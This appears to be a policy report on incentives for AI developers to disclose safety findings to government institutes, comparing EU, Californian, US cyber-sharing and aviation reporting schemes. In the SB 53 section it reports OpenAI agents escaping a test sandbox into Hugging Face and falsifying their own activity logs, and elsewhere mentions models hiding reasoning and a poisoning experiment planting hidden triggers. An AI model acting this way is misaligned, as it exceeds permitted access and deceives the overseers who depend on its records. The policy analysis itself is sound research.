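Anthropic shared Mythos with AISI about five months before it shared it with ENISA. ENISA has some intelligence ties through the national cyber agencies it works with, such as Spain's, which is part of the country's intelligence service. But its ties are looser than AISI's, so the order counts against the hypothesis that intelligence ties are the main thing holding developers back.

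Some of the evidence is consistent with fear of regulation. AISI cannot punish anyone, while the Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers. Anthropic gave access to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, and a developer wary of the regulator might prefer such an agency. But Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU sources* presents the choice of ENISA as part of an arrangement for secure access, and OpenAI made its offer in May knowing that the Commission would gain the power to fine.

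Those powers may have helped the EU get access to Mythos. Regnier said in May that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once enforcement began. ENISA got access less than six weeks after that date. But the threat was weaker than it sounded, because the Act's duties depend on a model being on the European market, and Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected partners. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company.

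Technical capacity is a more convincing explanation. The AI Office employed more than 140 people in 2026, but only a little over 40 worked in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). AISI had about 100 technical staff and almost three years' experience of testing unreleased models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in July that the EU would have a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of the year and more capacity for evaluating models by 2027 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until the platform was ready, developers had good reason to ask where the EU would keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

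Pressure from Washington explains more than location alone, which explains little because AISI is also outside the United States. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reported in May that American officials had recently blocked wider distribution of Mythos Preview on security grounds. Export controls blocked foreign access in June, and Anthropic's continued coordination with the US government over foreign partners could account for much of the delay from July to September.

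American pressure and Europe's limited facilities explain most of the wait. Intelligence ties may still have mattered indirectly, if American officials were more comfortable with Mythos going to an institute linked to GCHQ, the NSA's old ally. No official has said so, and the White House asked in September that new models be kept from AISI, so such trust had limits. But if this explanation is right, AISI's tie to GCHQ got it *more* access than the EU had.

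### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster response agency.

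A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives three months as the normal interval between summaries and provides a confidential online portal. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to such information, which can concern models that a company never releases.

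The law exempts incident reports and the summaries from public-records requests, but it lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. The portal also belongs to the state's cybersecurity centre, in which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have seats by law. A California report could therefore reach an intelligence agency, although there is no evidence that one has.

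Penalties are small for companies of this size. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and replaced public disclosure of the assessments of internal use with confidential summaries.

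These definitions soon proved too narrow. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this was because the break-in killed or injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and began in a safety evaluation. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and its agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer might therefore argue that the exception does not apply, but the state did not take that view.

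SB 53 remained in force in September 2026, but there are no figures on how many reports it has produced. The state's first annual summary of incidents, with company names removed, is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the only detailed public accusation of noncompliance. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its published safety commitments, which the law had made binding, when it released a new coding model (Fortune (2026)).

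### What compulsion adds

Comparing AISI with either regime cannot isolate the effect of intelligence ties, because the AI Office also differs from AISI in its legal powers, facilities and relations with Washington, and the Californian office does not test models at all. The comparison is more useful for showing what happens when the law requires developers to disclose information.

Legal penalties raise the expected cost of withholding information, but by much more in the European Union than in California. Suppose a developer with annual sales of $20 billion sees a 5 per cent chance of being caught and fined the maximum for hiding a reportable finding. The largest European fine would be $600 million, so the expected cost of hiding the finding is $30 million. In California, the expected cost for one violation is $50,000. In the earlier example with an intelligence tie, disclosing a new hacking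 ability would have cost the developer $2 million more than it gained. The expected European fine is far larger than that gap, while the Californian one would offset very little of it.

However, the law has to specify what must be disclosed before it can punish anyone for hiding it. Within those limits, it can secure a minimum level of disclosure by a known date, even from a company that dislikes the recipient. It also binds competitors equally, which reduces the fear that a company will be at a disadvantage if it discloses more than its rivals. But according to the open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding European duties rely on developers' own declarations, which the EU cannot yet verify.

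It is much harder for a law to require companies to report early suspicions than incidents. An engineer may suspect that a model is hiding its reasoning but have nothing that counts as an incident, and the reporting deadline doesn't start running until the company decides that there has been one. Telling a regulator early also creates a record of when the company first knew, which could later help to prove undue delay, so the company's lawyers might reasonably advise waiting for better evidence. Companies may find it easier to share an early suspicion with AISI, regardless of its links to GCHQ, because it has no power to fine them.

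Help with testing is difficult to compel for a different reason. The Commission can demand access to a model on the European market and even to its source code. But when AISI's testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards, the company also helped them by switching off its system for banning accounts and explaining policies they could not have known to ask about. A regulator could order a company to switch off such a system once it knew the system existed, but explanations that the regulator doesn't know to request depend on engineers who want the test to succeed.

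Whistleblowers can supply some of what companies leave out. The AI Office has opened a channel for them, and SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or to "a federal authority", which presumably includes CAISI and even the NSA. The protection does not cover contractors or reports to private evaluators such as METR. An employee who has noticed only a puzzling transcript may not be able to show a specific and substantial danger, and would risk their job by reporting the transcript without the company's permission.

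## Cyber threat sharing with the US government since 2015

For about a decade, American companies have been able to send technical information about hackers to a civilian agency, which passes it to other agencies, including the NSA. Participation is voluntary, as it is with AISI and CAISI, but here auditors have counted the participants and the volume of information shared. If companies hold back because an intelligence agency will see what they send, those figures may show it.

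### Technology companies after Snowden

Companies had a recent reason to distrust the NSA when the system began. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and others under secret legal orders. That October the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ had also tapped the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.

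Google and Yahoo responded by encrypting the traffic between their data centres, and in 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that it could not unlock them itself. Several companies asked the secret surveillance court to let them publish figures on the orders they received, and the government settled with them in January 2014. The companies kept obeying the orders, as the law required, but cooperated less where they had a choice.

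This is strong evidence that an intelligence tie can change how technology companies behave. But those companies were defending their users' messages and their own reputations abroad after a leak had exposed a secret programme. The AI institutes' ties to intelligence agencies are largely public, and what AI developers have to protect is their own secrets. A closer parallel would be a developer discovering that an institute had been passing far more information to the NSA or GCHQ than anyone had admitted.

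### How the 2015 Act works

Congress wanted companies to report more about hackers, and companies wanted legal protection for doing so. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, enacted in December 2015, came out of discussions about such protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Apple and Dropbox had publicly opposed the bill in October 2015 on privacy grounds.

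The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attack came from, and the defensive measures that stop attacks. Suppose a bank finds that malicious emails are coming from a particular address. Before reporting the address, the bank must remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows identifies a specific person, or use software to remove it (U.S. Code). It then sends the indicator to the Department of Homeland Security through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system run by the department's cyber agency, CISA. Software flags any remaining details that might be personal, and an analyst checks them. CISA distributes the indicator without the bank's name, which it can give to other federal agencies only if the bank consents.

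The U.S. Code requires CISA to share indicators from this system automatically with "all of the appropriate Federal entities", which include the Defense Department (the NSA's parent department), the Commerce Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA received indicators through the system in 2023 and 2024, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). It also supplied some of its own. A company that read the law would have known that using the civilian portal meant sharing with the NSA.

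The Act bars lawsuits against companies for sharing indicators in line with its rules, but when the recipient is the government, this protection generally depends on using the Homeland Security process (U.S. Code (2015)). Companies therefore have a legal reason to use the civilian portal rather than go directly to the NSA. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), the Act also exempts the information from public-records requests and prohibits federal, state and local authorities from using it for regulation and enforcement. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) describes this last protection more cautiously, as limits on regulatory enforcement, and adds that sharing does not waive a company's legal privilege.

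The limits on enforcement restrict the purposes for which the information can be used, and the EU's AI Act has no restriction of this kind. Prosecutors may still use the information for certain listed crimes. The Justice Department doesn't count how often they do, but senior prosecutors generally told the joint report's auditors that they could not recall a case that used it as evidence.

### Lapses and extensions

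Since 2025, these protections have lapsed and then depended on short-term extensions. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It was due to expire again on January 30, 2026, and four days later Congress extended it to September 30 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

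In November banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). They hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

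Information that companies shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection. But a company deciding whether to set up a new sharing system cannot be sure the protection will still exist when the system is ready. CISA officials told auditors in 2025 that the volume of indicators would probably fall if the Act expired. The published audits cover the years to 2024, so they don't show whether the volume fell.

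### What the auditors counted

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general has audited the system every two years. The table uses CISA's own data as compiled in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except for the 2016 volume, which comes from the office's 2020 report. "Other participants" are mostly companies but also include state and local governments and foreign bodies.

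| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

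Figures for the volume of information shared are much less reliable than those for the number of participants. Auditors from the DHS Office of Inspector General could not confirm the 2019 and 2020 volumes (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022). CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and the agency's documents were incomplete and contradicted one another.

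The totals also seem to count many indicators twice. The figures for 2017 and 2018 match the sum of the federal and private feeds, but according to the 2020 audit, the federal feed already contained everything in the private one. In 2024, one cybersecurity platform that had joined in March added more than four million entries, probably the same ones, to each of the two main collections. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.45 million, up from 1.05 million the year before but far short of a tenfold rise.

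Most participants in the system also did not contribute to it. In 2017 only two of the 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA, and in 2018 only nine of 252 did. The rest used it to receive indicators from others. The number of participants would therefore be a very misleading measure of their candor, as would the number of developers that have signed agreements with CAISI.

### Why participation fell

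The number of participants halved in 2021, but the volume of sharing fell by only 18 per cent. Volume then fell by 92 per cent in 2022, although few participants withdrew that year.

The auditors attribute most of the 2022 fall to one federal agency, which had shared about nine million indicators before it stopped. The agency stopped because of "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its own system, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The largest recorded drop in sharing therefore came from within the government rather than from a company.

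The auditors mainly blame poor recruitment for the loss of participants. CISA had no strategy for finding and keeping contributors, and it stopped promoting the system in May 2022 without explaining why. One major stakeholder learned of the system only through its own research. But the steepest fall in participation came before CISA stopped promoting the system, so the halt cannot have caused it. Staffing explains the fall somewhat better. CISA ended two contractor positions in August 2021 for lack of money, and the system's programme manager spent only a fifth of her time on it in 2018. Yet the number of participants grew between 2018 and 2020, so the audits leave much of the 2021 fall unexplained.

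The NSA's access is an even less likely cause. The law had provided for it from the start, and the number of participants nearly tripled in the first four years. Federal agencies also left at about the same rate as other participants. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of agencies fell from 52 to 18 and the number of other participants from 252 to 87, a drop of 65 per cent in each case. Federal agencies have much less to fear from the NSA than companies do, so the two groups probably left for a shared reason, such as the quality of the system.

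Fear of the NSA is harder to rule out as a reason why so few participants contributed in the first place. A company that feared the NSA could join and receive everyone else's indicators without sending any, but a company with no such fear might do the same, because contributing took staff time and brought it no extra information.

### What participants said

The auditors also asked participants and officials about the system and its problems.

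| Period reviewed | Who answered | Problems they described |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 17 of 44 participants contacted: 10 federal, 7 other | Too few staff; uncertainty about how to share; indicators without enough context |
| 2019–2020 | 3 federal and 5 other bodies interviewed; 4 survey replies | Too few staff; technical obstacles; false alarms; some federal bodies' worries about foreign recipients |
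| 2023–2024, Homeland Security | 10 of 135 participants contacted, all private; CISA officials | Participants found the system useful; officials cited poor software support and federal reluctance |
| 2023–2024, joint report | Officials from seven departments and offices | Companies' fears about regulation, lawsuits and competition; too many indicators; poor quality |

None of these lists includes fear of intelligence agencies. The most common complaint was that the information was not very useful. Eleven of the 17 participants in the 2020 audit said indicators lacked the background needed to act on them. Some participants also wanted a better way to give CISA feedback. In the next audit, a federal agency complained that CISA had been slow to confirm whether the indicators the agency reported were adequate.

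The joint report describes the concerns most like those of AI developers. Justice Department officials said some companies expected cooperation with law enforcement to harm their business or bring regulatory trouble. Others thought sharing could disrupt their operations, help competitors or break antitrust law. These companies were apparently worried about other parts of government and about private lawsuits, even though the Act had offered protection against both for years. They may not have trusted the protections, or may not have known about them.

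The surveys are weak evidence about whether the NSA's access bothered companies. Few participants replied, and a company that had left because it distrusted the government would be especially unlikely to answer a government auditor. The joint report gives officials' impressions of companies, which they offered when asked about barriers between federal agencies. Nobody seems to have asked companies directly about the NSA's access. The answers suggest that other problems were more pressing, but they can't establish that companies weren't worried about the NSA.

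The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also reviewed threat sharing in 2023. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the GAO recommended better information sharing "with and by the federal government". Sharing by the government matters because companies have less reason to contribute when they receive little of value in return.

Other evidence suggests that some companies accepted closer ties to secret work. The Department of Homeland Security maintained 1,536 active security clearances for people in the private sector in 2017 and 1,991 in 2024. US Cyber Command, a military command that shares its leader with the NSA, also runs a programme for exchanging threat information with companies. The audits do not cover how many companies take part or whether any had left CISA's system, but a company that refused all contact with intelligence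 agencies would have little use for clearances or the programme.

### What applies to AI developers

The reasons companies gave for withholding cyber threat information may not apply to AI developers, because the information is very different. A threat indicator is usually a small, standard piece of data about an outsider, while a developer's internal finding is rare and valuable and concerns its own model.

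The inequality used earlier left out the cost of preparing information, which can decide whether a company shares an indicator. Suppose an analyst spends 15 minutes checking and formatting one, at a cost of $20. The company receives other participants' indicators whether or not it contributes, so it may gain only $1 from sending its own. It would keep the indicator to itself even if the NSA could never see it. A developer might spend $20,000 preparing a report on a new hacking ability, but in the earlier example the expected harm from disclosing that ability to an institute with an intelligence tie was $14 million. Preparation costs hardly affect the developer's decision, while a small change in its fears could reverse it. The absence of such fears from the cyber surveys is therefore only weak evidence that AI developers don't have them.

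Anonymity is also much harder to offer AI developers. CISA could hide one bank among more than 200 participants, and an address used by criminals reveals little about who reported it. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If one of them told CAISI that an unreleased model had learned to break into hardened networks, NSA analysts could probably guess the company even with its name removed.

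Some of what developers know resembles a threat indicator. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack, reportedly breaking into devices with stolen passwords. A developer of one of those services could report the attacker's account, addresses and methods without revealing anything damaging about its own research. Anthropic's promise to share threat intelligence with the government covers this kind of information. The Act's definition of an indicator also includes security vulnerabilities, so a flaw that a model finds in another company's software would probably qualify. A strange episode in a model's training probably would not qualify unless it involved an attack or a security weakness.

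The record suggests that putting a civilian agency in charge can attract companies even when the NSA receives the information. But few of them contributed, despite the civilian portal and the legal protections. An AI institute may have to give developers something useful in return, as AISI and CAISI have done by finding weaknesses that developers then fixed.

Access to secret intelligence may be a less useful reward than it sounds. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a few companies that run essential services. It shared none in 2024, having decided that the results did not justify the cost of technology and labour. Treasury officials complained that classified warnings from other agencies were hard to act on, and that declassified ones often arrived without explanation. AI developers may get more from classified expertise than from lists of suspicious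 addresses, because they need help judging a model's knowledge of weapons or codes.

An AI institute would also depend on very few sources. When one federal agency left CISA's system, the federal collection shrank by 99 per cent in a year. The gap was obvious because the agency had been sending millions of indicators. A developer could do more harm if it stopped volunteering its two or three most worrying findings each year, and the institute might not notice.

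## Measures proposed to keep developers disclosing

If an institute would not notice a missing report, it depends on the developer choosing to send it. Researchers, officials and companies have proposed encouraging disclosure by reducing one of the risks that developers fear, rewarding those who disclose, or penalising those who do not. Two older schemes, one for American pilots and one for British organisations under cyber-attack, have already used several of these ideas.

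### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975 so that such warnings would reach more people. It offered limited immunity to those who reported, but few did, because the FAA read the reports and could suspend pilots' licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which knew a great deal about aviation but had no power over pilots, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received more than two million reports.

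The form has a strip for the sender's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, post it back and keep no copy. They also remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish the sender. It can still discover a violation by other means, such as radar records. Even then it imposes no fine or suspension if:

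- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having met the deadline. The FAA can still enter the violation on the pilot's record.

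AI institutes could not copy the anonymity, because there are so few frontier developers and a tester has to know which model to examine. Kolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their 2024 reporting scheme, which would remove names from damaging reports sent to other developers and outside experts but give the full version to government recipients with good security.

Separating the body that receives disclosures from the regulator would be easier to copy. CAISI is in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports, so a developer reporting to CAISI is in roughly the same position as a pilot reporting to the FAA, the aviation regulator, in 1975.

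### GCHQ's promise about the data-protection regulator

In Britain the trusted recipient is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In September 2023 the centre signed a memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, and promised not to give it information that an organisation had shared in confidence after a cyber-attack unless the organisation consented. The regulator, which can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, agreed to explore lower penalties for organisations that work with the centre.

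The promise does not cancel an organisation's own duties. A company that loses personal data must generally tell the regulator within 72 hours if people could be harmed, whatever it has told the centre.

The memorandum allows the regulator to send the centre information about incidents, including details of particular organisations where the matter is nationally significant. If companies had feared GCHQ more than the regulator, the reassurance should have come from the regulator, as a promise to keep their secrets from GCHQ.

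The pilots' case and the British one both suggest that companies and professionals worry most about whether a recipient could punish them or would tell someone who can. But the British evidence is indirect, because the promise shows what officials thought was deterring companies, and there are no published figures on whether reports increased afterwards. A company with hackers in its network is also a victim asking for help, whereas a frontier developer may have something that a signals intelligence agency wants for its own use, as Google and Yahoo did when the NSA and GCHQ tapped their cables.

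### Confidentiality and control of the files

Confidentiality agreements lower the risk to developers' trade secrets and reputations, and the law already supports them. American officials who reveal trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from public requests. British law has similar exemptions. It also exempts outright any information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to GCHQ, so an intelligence tie can strengthen this protection.

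However, these rules mainly keep information from outsiders. An agreement could bar officials from giving a test result to the press and still let one part of the Commerce Department send it to another. Enforcement is also weak, because a company may never find out who leaked a design, and the confidentiality clause in Executive Order 14409 gives developers no right they can enforce in court.

Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", in which developers share different details with different recipients. A safety incident report sent to other developers would describe what the model did but omit its architecture, training methods and data. A company could also choose which government bodies receive its evidence of a dangerous ability. Kolt and two co-authors were working at Google DeepMind at the time, so the scheme reflects some knowledge of what a developer might accept.

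Another way to protect trade secrets is to let testers examine a model without taking it away. They can work at the developer's offices, as METR did at OpenAI, or use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. The developer loads its model into the enclave and the institute loads its questions. Only the agreed results come out, so neither side gets access to what the other loaded.

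Testing at the developer's offices gives the developer a lot of control over what testers see, and the NSA is unlikely to take a classified test to a company's own computers. An enclave solves part of that problem, but it runs only the tests that someone has thought to write, so it cannot replace an engineer who volunteers something odd. Neither method addresses export controls, because a damaging conclusion is short enough for a tester to remember.

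### Limits on use and onward sharing

Under purpose limitation, the institute could use a developer's finding to test the model and help fix it, but the Commerce Department could not cite the finding, or anything derived from it, when imposing export controls on the model. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits regulators in a similar way, but Commerce has not published such a rule for CAISI.

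The Census Bureau, which is also part of the Commerce Department, has long had a stricter rule that lets it use a company's survey answers only for statistics. Staff who reveal the answers can go to prison for up to five years, and courts cannot obtain the copies that the company keeps. A bureau and a regulator can therefore be in the same department without sharing all their information.

The rule would be harder to enforce for AI. A statistician has little reason to remember one company's answers, but an export official who hears that a model can break into power stations will remember, and can ask the NSA to test the model for that ability once it is public. The developer would then have to prove that the second investigation began with its own report. Aviation law has the same gap, but the FAA closes much of it by promising to waive most penalties.

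Requiring an institute to get consent before sharing a developer's report is a broader protection because it covers every harm developers fear. Intelligence agencies use a version of this rule among themselves. When an agency marks a document "originator controlled", the recipient must ask before passing it on. An institute could accept a developer's report on the same terms and ask permission before showing it to the NSA.

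A developer with a veto might refuse to involve the only experts who understand the finding, or take a week to decide during an emergency. The veto could also be hard to use, because few companies would feel free to refuse if CAISI asked for permission to consult the NSA a few weeks before a launch. Officials would probably interpret a refusal as bad news, as in the theory of silence discussed earlier.

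### Protection from penalties for prompt reports

Kolt and colleagues also propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability that arises from reporting. They suggest copying the Environmental Protection Agency, which already has such a policy. If a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and repairs the damage promptly, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine. It still takes back any money the company saved by breaking the law.

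Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a Californian computer fraud law and that its models' autonomy is no defence. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a detailed report to an institute could become evidence in a similar case. A safe harbour could keep the report out of court but leave victims free to sue with other evidence.

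Immunity offers developers much less protection from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security already reduces penalties for companies that report their own export violations, but an is-informed letter isn't a penalty, and the bureau can use one to restrict a model whose developer has done nothing wrong. Even full immunity for past conduct would therefore not have prevented the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

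Congress would have to pass a law to create a reliable safe harbour, because an agency cannot stop private lawsuits on its own. Duball reports that in September 2026 President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

### Giving developers something in return

An institute can also raise the benefit of disclosure. Under the 2024 scheme, a developer receives other companies' safety information only if it contributes its own. This would address the weakness of the cyber-sharing system, where most participants took information and gave none. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

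The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead with help from CAISI and the national cyber director. Banking, electric power and other industries have had such centres for years. Members report attacks, and analysts look for patterns and send out warnings.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want this centre to pass threat intelligence both ways between frontier developers and national security agencies. They worry about attackers who secretly tamper with a model, for example by planting text in public places where its developer will collect training data. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. A developer could easily miss 250 documents among billions, so an intelligence agency's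 warning that someone was planting them would be valuable. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that intelligence agency teams attack developers' systems to test their security, which would be a much closer tie than a seat on CAISI's taskforce.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls for an AI threat fusion center. American fusion centers bring together staff from several agencies to pool what they know. Pooling could improve the warnings developers get back, but it would also pass what they disclose to other agencies, so the center would need clear limits from the start on how agencies may use that information.

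The closest measure the government has launched is a July 2026 group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). A developer can report a flaw in somebody else's software without admitting anything about its own models, so the group's success would be little evidence of whether companies would report something strange that happened in training.

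### The White House accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give their safety staff enough authority, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce it.

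The companies later agreed on dates, which the White House published on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an outside auditor; announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

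Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

A company might tell an auditor things it would not tell an institute, because it chooses and pays the auditor and can sue if the auditor leaks them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that boards would review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), but none of the reported commitments requires a company to show those reports to CAISI. The accord could therefore leave directors better informed about their own company without making the company more candid with the government.

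The auditors may not learn much either. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safeguards, agree to examine only those safeguards, and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, wanted regulators to approve the auditors and use them to catch false or incomplete reports.

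American securities law has a procedure that could connect the auditors to an institute. An accountant who finds a serious illegal act must tell the company's management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows. If management fails to act and the accountant formally reports this to the full board, the company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the accountant must do so. Giving an AI auditor a similar duty would let directors disclose first and give them a strong reason to do so. But engineers might become more guarded around the auditor.

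### A task force under the Director of National Intelligence

In May, Commerce officials resisted a plan to put AI evaluation under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In early October, Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force meant to carry out the accord. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

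Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days for its work, which would take it to mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and infrastructure risks, biological and other dual-use dangers, and model control and accountability.

The task force brings intelligence and enforcement unusually close together. Stan says its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. A developer cannot assume that what it tells the task force will stay with people who only want to test models. The six companies still negotiated dates with it, but they were promising to hire auditors and hold meetings, which is much easier than volunteering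 bad news.

CISA, the civilian agency that receives cyber threat reports, is not on the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said its absence could hamper work with the companies that run essential services. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). CISA would be an obvious agency to receive these reports, and its parent department was supposed to lead the AI information-sharing centre.

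Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton would know the model because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. A similar body for AI could receive reports without belonging to any government department, much as NASA is separate from the FAA. But its members would be competitors, so companies might worry less about export controls and more about trade secrets.

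### Mandatory reporting

Governments can require developers to disclose information and penalize those that don't, as the European Union and California already do for some reports. Kolt and colleagues also propose sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, to give companies a reason to build proper internal procedures.

They also suggest a compromise that needs no new law. Developers would each pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A company that hid something would lose the rest. The hard part is finding someone every company trusts to judge good faith. For findings about a developer's own models, both the deposit and the liability safe harbour remain proposals.

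### One finding under each rule

Suppose a developer discovers, a month before it plans to release a model, that the model can take over power station control systems without human help. Nobody outside the company knows, and the developer has broken no law. It is deciding whether to tell an institute that works with the NSA.

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. They start from the earlier example of a hacking ability. Without any new rule, disclosure brings a benefit of 12 and expected harms of 3 for trade secrets, 8 for export controls and 3 for reputation.

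| Rule | What changes | Benefit | Total expected harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 12 | 3 + 8 + 3 = 14 | Withhold |
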